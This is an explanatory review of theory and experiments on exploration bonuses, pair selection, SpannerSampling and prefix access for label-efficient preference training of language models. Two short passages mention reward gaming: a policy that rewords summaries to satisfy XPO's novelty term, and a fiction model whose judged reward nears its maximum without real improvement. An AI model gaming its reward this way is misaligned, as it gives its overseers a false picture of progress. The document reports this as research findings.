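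The simulator is much larger than Gemma, which makes its preferences harder to learn than those of a small model. But its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whereas people may be inconsistent in ways that Bradley-Terry doesn't describe. Choosing pairs on which the heads disagree could then produce comparisons that are confusing for people instead of informative. A trial with human labelers would be needed to measure how much of the saving remains.

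The paper's most striking figure is a projection. It says that one million labels with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a thousandfold gain. To get there, Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate against the starting model with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. A billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the 200,000 training prompts in the experiment.

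Small errors in the fit have a large effect on a projection that far out. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the exponent $b$ must be about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for the offline one. If it were 1.8 times as large, the projected gain at a million labels would be about 230. The curve also assumes that both methods approach a 100% win rate. The projection fails if either one levels off earlier, and poor coverage is a reason to expect that offline training would.

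### New kinds of response, or faster learning about familiar ones?

Pair selection can only choose among responses that the policy has written. If an excellent response comes up once in 10,000 samples, it will be among the 16 candidates for about 0.16% of prompts. A random pair from those 16 would include it one time in eight, so even perfect selection makes a labeler at most eight times as likely to see it. The method therefore mainly speeds up learning about responses that the policy already writes fairly often. Over hundreds of updates, the policy can come to write responses that were once rare, but only if each step toward them is an improvement that the reward model recognizes.

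Exploration bonuses can in principle do more, because they change which responses the policy generates, but they have little opportunity to do so in the usual experiments. In a three-round run, the starting model generates the first batch of responses, so the bonus influences only the second and third. The final policy also trains with the bonus, but no later labels correct its mistakes.

Low probability under the reference is also a poor measure of novelty. A policy can reword the same summary throughout, making its text much less likely under the reference and satisfying XPO's exploration term without trying a new idea. DEPO's features may capture more of the meaning, but nobody has shown that they distinguish a new approach from a new style.

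The strongest sign of wider search is that GEB has a higher pass@16 than DPO on math problems, where a checker confirms the answers. But this result doesn't include a comparison with many samples from the starting model, so it doesn't show that the bonus found new kinds of response. On current evidence, both the bonus and pair selection help a policy learn faster from responses it can already produce, and pair selection has the larger measured effect.

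## Can any method find responses the starting model almost never gives?

To find a good but rare response, the model has to generate enough samples for it to appear, and labelers have to judge enough of them to show that it is good. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count samples and labels separately. They prove that active exploration can limit the number of labels whatever the starting model, but that no algorithm in their framework can avoid generating the many samples needed to find a rare response.

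### Counting labels and samples separately

In Foster and colleagues' framework, the learner can access the language model only by sampling from it. It submits a prompt and receives one response, along with a list of $d$ numbers, called features, that describe the response. The learner then decides whether to request a label for that response. In the main results, a label is a direct reward score, not a comparison. The framework counts samples and labels separately.

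The learner may also request samples from adjusted versions of the model,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\langle \theta,\, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\beta}$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the feature list, $\theta$ is a list of $d$ adjustable weights, and $\langle \theta, \phi \rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Setting $\theta$ to zero gives the starting model. This is similar to training only the last layer of a language model. The theory assumes that some $\theta$ gives the policy with the highest KL-penalized reward, which implies that reward differences are linear in the features.

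Online DPO labels every response it samples, so it needs as many labels as samples, and more of both as good responses get rarer. Because of its bonus, XPO can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in this setting with a number of labels that grows like $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, however rarely the starting model writes a good response.

### The lower bound on generation

For generation, Foster and colleagues prove that the number of samples must be at least of the order of

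$$\min\big\{C_{\text{whole}},\; e^{R/\beta}\big\}, \qquad C_{\text{whole}} = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward range, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the highest KL-penalized reward. $C_{\text{whole}}$, the coverage coefficient, is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ raises the probability of any response.

Suppose the best response to a prompt earns a reward of 1, all others earn 0, and the starting model writes the best response once in 10,000 samples. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy writes it almost every time, so $C_{\text{whole}}$ is about 10,000. The other term, $e^{20}$, is about 485 million. The bound is therefore about 10,000 samples for this prompt, ignoring a constant factor.

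A stronger KL penalty lowers the bound only by making the goal less ambitious. At $\beta = 0.2$, the second term is just 148, but even the optimal policy writes the best response only 1.5% of the time.

The formal theorem is slightly weaker than this summary. For $R = 1$, its exponent is $1/(2\beta)$, and it applies only when there are at least about $1/\beta^3$ features, or 8,000 at $\beta = 0.05$. Neither difference changes the 10,000 in the example. But with 8,000 features, $d^2$ alone is 64 million, so XPO is guaranteed to use fewer labels than labeling every sample only when good responses are much rarer than one in 10,000.

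### Why a bonus doesn't escape the bound

The proof uses a single prompt with one good response. The starting model almost always gives an ordinary response whose features are all zero. Once in 10,000 samples, it gives the good response, whose features point in an unknown direction in 8,000-dimensional space.

This problem requires few labels. Once the learner samples the good response, its features show that it is new, and two labels are enough to show that it beats the ordinary one. Until then, every sample is the same text with the same zeros, and nothing the learner has seen helps it find the good response.

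The learner can use a bonus computed from those samples only to choose a new $\theta$. Sampling from $\pi_\theta$ multiplies the odds of the good response by at most $e \approx 2.7$, unless $\theta$ has a component larger than $\beta$ along the hidden direction. At most one direction in 22,000 has such a component, so guessing directions is no faster than continuing to sample. The learner could also ask for labels on texts the model has never produced, but the number of possible texts is enormous.

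There are 8,000 possible directions here, so moving away from the familiar response doesn't determine which one to take. In the two-response problem that XPO's bonus solved, there was only one other response to move toward.

### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and whose generation cost grows no faster with $C_{\text{whole}}$ than a polynomial. It works as follows:

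1. Draw a prompt and sample many pairs of responses to it from the starting model.
2. For each pair, take the difference between the two feature lists and measure how poorly the pairs collected so far cover that difference. The measure is the same kind of matrix formula as DEPO's bonus.
3. When a pair exceeds a set threshold, label both responses, add the pair to the collection and move on to the next prompt. Discard the other pairs without labeling them. The finished collection is the *spanner*.
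4. Fit a reward estimate to all the labels.
5. For a new prompt, sample one response from the starting model as a comparison, then keep sampling candidates from the same model. Accept each candidate with a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is its estimated advantage over the comparison response. If the spanner covers that pair poorly, treat the advantage as zero.
6. Label the accepted candidate and the comparison response, and repeat from step 4.

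The algorithm puts its computation into sampling because unlabeled samples don't count toward the label budget. Drawing more candidates in steps 1 to 3 makes the spanner more complete without increasing the maximum number of labels, because only a limited number of pairs can be new in a space with $d$ dimensions.

Step 5 produces responses from an improved policy even though no training has made the model more likely to write them. Setting poorly supported advantages to zero limits how many samples this takes. Otherwise, an error in the reward estimate could shift the improved policy toward responses so rare that finding one to accept would take far more than about $C_{\text{whole}}$ samples.

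When $\varepsilon$ is at most $\beta$, the number of labels grows like $d^2R^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ and does not depend on coverage. The number of samples grows like $C_{\text{whole}}R^2/\beta^2$ times the square of the number of labels. SpannerSampling therefore matches the lower bound in its dependence on coverage, but the other factors in its sample count are large.

The final policy is also slow to use, because it still has to generate and reject candidates for every answer. With the constants in the published pseudocode, accepting one response takes about $59\,C_{\text{whole}}$ samples on average, or 590,000 in the example. Training a model to imitate the accepted responses might avoid this, but the guarantee doesn't cover that step.

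The algorithm needs only a different loss in step 4 to learn from comparisons. The number of labels required then increases by the familiar factor of $e^{R}$.

### Why changing the training objective isn't enough

XPO and similar methods change the loss and label whatever the trained policy writes. Foster and colleagues prove that no such method can match SpannerSampling in polynomial time, whatever loss it uses. This holds even if the running time can be polynomial in $e^{1/\beta}$, which is at least as large as $C_{\text{whole}}$ when the reward range is 1.

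The proof encodes a logic puzzle in the features. Each informative response stands for one clause of a formula, and the hidden reward weights stand for a true/false assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A policy $\pi_\theta$ gives an uninformative response nearly every time unless its own weights satisfy a large share of the clauses, so finding a policy that is useful to sample from means nearly solving the puzzle. SpannerSampling doesn't need such a policy because it samples from the starting model and filters the results.

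The result assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve, even for algorithms that use randomness. It applies only to the adjusted policies defined above, and only in the worst case. If the conjecture holds, XPO's loss can't have an efficient general solution for these policies. The result doesn't show that gradient descent on the same loss fails on ordinary prompts, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether training a different kind of policy could work.

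Pair selection, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, is closer to SpannerSampling than to XPO because it filters the generated responses before labeling any. However, it chooses from only 16 candidates per prompt.

### Whole responses or single steps

The lower bound assumes that every sample is a complete response to the prompt. A learner that can continue from a chosen prefix may do much better, because each step can be likely given the text before it even when the whole response is rare.

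In the ten-choice example, where a random starting model gets each step right with probability 0.5, $C_{\text{whole}}$ is 1,024 for a policy that always writes the right sequence. The step-level coefficient compares the two policies' probabilities for one step at a time:

$$C_{\text{step}} = \max_{h,\,x,\,a_1,\ldots,a_h}\; \frac{\pi^*(a_h \mid x, a_1,\ldots,a_{h-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h \mid x, a_1,\ldots,a_{h-1})}$$

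where $a_h$ is the $h$-th step. Here it is $1/0.5 = 2$. If the learner could tell immediately whether a step was right, it would need two tries per step on average, or 20 for the whole response.

Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that works backward from the last step, learning which continuations lead to more reward and collecting informative prefixes to train from. A step can be a token or something longer, such as a lemma in a proof. The amount of generation the algorithm needs is polynomial in $C_{\text{step}}$ and the number of labels, and the number of labels is polynomial in the length of the response.

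The improvement requires the further assumption that the optimal policy chooses every step according to the same kind of linear formula. The best next step depends on everything that could follow it, so the features of a prefix must indicate how promising that prefix is. Even a reward that is a sum over steps doesn't guarantee this. Foster and colleagues call the algorithm a proof of concept, and its other polynomial factors are much worse than SpannerSampling's.

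### What access to prefixes is worth

*The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (Rege, 2026) isolates the value of returning to a prefix. In its main example, a model has one hidden path through $H$ steps. While the text follows the path, the model gives the correct next token a slightly higher probability than the others. After one wrong token, all options are equally likely, so the model's probabilities give no more information about the path.

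Suppose each step has three options and the model picks the correct one half the time. The first column of results below gives Rege's lower bound on the number of queries needed by a learner that always starts at the prompt and has to identify the last step correctly two-thirds of the time. The second gives a number of queries that is enough for a learner that can choose prefixes to recover the whole path with 95% probability.

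| Steps | Needed, starting at the prompt | Enough, with chosen prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 171 | 1,920 |
| 40 | 183 billion | 9,480 |

The number of samples needed when starting from the prompt grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$, while on the order of $H \log H$ samples are enough when starting from chosen prefixes. At ten steps, the guarantee for chosen prefixes is too loose to show any benefit, but at forty the difference is very large.

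The learner samples the first token repeatedly, keeps the most common one, samples the second token from there, and so on, so it only needs to restart from partial responses it has already sampled. If every sample must start at the prompt, more detailed output doesn't make up for that restriction. Even if the model reveals its full next-token probabilities along each sampled response, the learner sees the informative ones only when a sample happens to follow the most common tokens.

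Once the learner can choose prefixes, what it observes at each one starts to matter. Rege constructs another set of models that all have the same most likely token at every prefix and differ only in the less likely ones. A learner that sees only the top token can't tell these models apart, but one that sees repeated samples or full probabilities can.

The same gap appears in KL-penalized training with a reward for the final answer. An algorithm that can query the model from prefixes it chooses needs only one reward query and on the order of $H \log H$ model queries to find the exact optimum with high probability. If every model query starts at the prompt and the number of reward queries stays fixed, the number of model queries must grow exponentially with $H$.

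Here, the starting model itself favors the correct token at every step, and the learner is given no correct solution, unlike in PrefixRL's worst-case separation. Access to prefixes lets the learner recover knowledge already in the model's step-by-step probabilities, but it wouldn't reveal an idea whose first step has low probability under the model.

### Judging a partial response

If the starting model doesn't favor the right step, the learner needs some other sign that a prefix is promising. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, compare a reward for the complete response with a checker that reports after each step whether the response is correct so far. They study linear models in which each prompt has one correct response of $N$ steps, with $k$ options per step. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of reward queries grows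 like $k^N$ with only a final reward and like $Nk$ with the step-by-step checker. With 40 steps and two options per step, $k^N$ is about a trillion and $Nk$ is 80.

Finding one exact response with an all-or-nothing reward takes many labels. SpannerSampling needs fewer labels when rewards are linear in the features, because a label on one response then helps predict the rewards of others. An all-or-nothing reward for one exact response doesn't have this structure.

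Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also show why a model's average success rate can be misleading. Suppose the starting model has a 10% chance of answering correctly on 95% of prompts and does no better than random guessing on the other 5%. Training with a final reward can reduce the error to about 5% with fairly few queries, but going much lower can take exponentially many. In their simulations, responses that started with almost no probability stayed that way under final rewards but became more likely when the checker marked each step.

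But the checker has to be accurate. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that a sampler that can continue from any prefix and score it with an approximate reward model can still need exponentially many tries as the number of steps grows. In the problem used for the proof, which has $B$ options at each of $T$ steps, $Q$ tries succeed with probability at most $Q/B^{2T/3}$. With two options at each of 30 steps, a thousand tries succeed at most about 0.1% of the time. A reward model trained to compare finished summaries may score half-written ones inaccurately, so access to prefixes alone doesn't solve the problem for preference learning.

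### Representation-based exploration

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of SpannerSampling on real models, using checkable rewards. The method, RepExp, represents each response by averaging the model's last-layer activations over all tokens and compressing the result to 512 numbers. From a large pool of responses, it picks one at random, then repeatedly adds the response least covered by those already chosen. A program checks the chosen responses in order.

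With Qwen2.5-14B, this improved the average number of checks before the first correct answer by about 50% over random choice, on two sets of math problems, a programming test and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. On the hardest Game of 24 puzzles, Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks. Weaker models gained little or did worse, probably because their activations are worse at distinguishing good ideas. RepExp also didn't help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which produces incoherent text that may look novel.

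The pools contained 6,400 responses per problem, or 8,192 for AIME 2025. As the theory predicts, RepExp therefore saved labels but not computation, and it couldn't find a correct answer that was missing from the pool.

RepExp can still be worthwhile when checking a candidate takes far more resources than generating one. In a protein design test, researchers drew 2,048 candidate sequences for each of many lengths. Random selection took an average of 240.3 checks to find a plausible protein, compared with 6.7 for RepExp. The checks used software that predicts protein structure, so the result doesn't show how many of the proteins would work in a laboratory.

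Tuyls and colleagues also tried searching during generation by adding a novelty bonus to each possible next token. On 200 of the hardest MATH problems that the model could solve, this method found fewer correct answers than ordinary sampling when each generated only a few responses, but more once the number of responses passed roughly 500 to 650. It needs no pool, but it adds at least one extra pass through the model per token.

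### Does the bonus help in training?

For training, Tuyls and colleagues add a bonus to GRPO's reward:

$$r(x,y_i) + c\, h_i^{\top}\Big(\lambda I + \sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1} h_i$$

where $h_i$ is the list of 512 numbers for response $i$, the sum runs over the group of responses to the same prompt, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $\lambda = c = 1$ and every list has length 1. If seven of eight responses have identical lists and the eighth is unrelated, the seven get a bonus of 0.125 each and the eighth gets 0.5. So even when all eight answers are wrong, the policy still has something to learn from, although the signal only favors being different.

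With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy trained with RepExp solved as many AIME 2024 problems in 80 attempts as plain GRPO did in 256. At large numbers of attempts, plain GRPO fell below the starting model, while RepExp matched or exceeded the starting model. RepExp's answers were also less likely under the starting model, whereas GRPO's were more likely. This is good evidence that the bonus prevents some of the usual loss of coverage. To show that RepExp finds solutions the starting model almost never gives, the researchers would have to draw many thousands of samples from the starting model on the newly solved problems, because a one-in-10,000 solution would usually not appear in the 256 attempts they used at most.

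A cruder bonus did less well in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), which trained an agent to answer questions by searching for documents. The agent received a small extra reward for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had found. It could solve four problems of the hardest type that the starting model could not, but it could no longer solve three others. Training without the bonus gave a larger net gain. The starting model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so the bonus could add little variety.

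Rewarding novelty is riskier when no program can check the answers. DEPO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses almost the same features with preference labels, but its gains were small. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write fiction, with another model judging the stories against a fixed set of criteria. The training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. Changing the reward to add criteria one at a time and compare stories in pairs, without a novelty bonus, kept the policy improving for more than 1,000 updates. People preferred its stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time.
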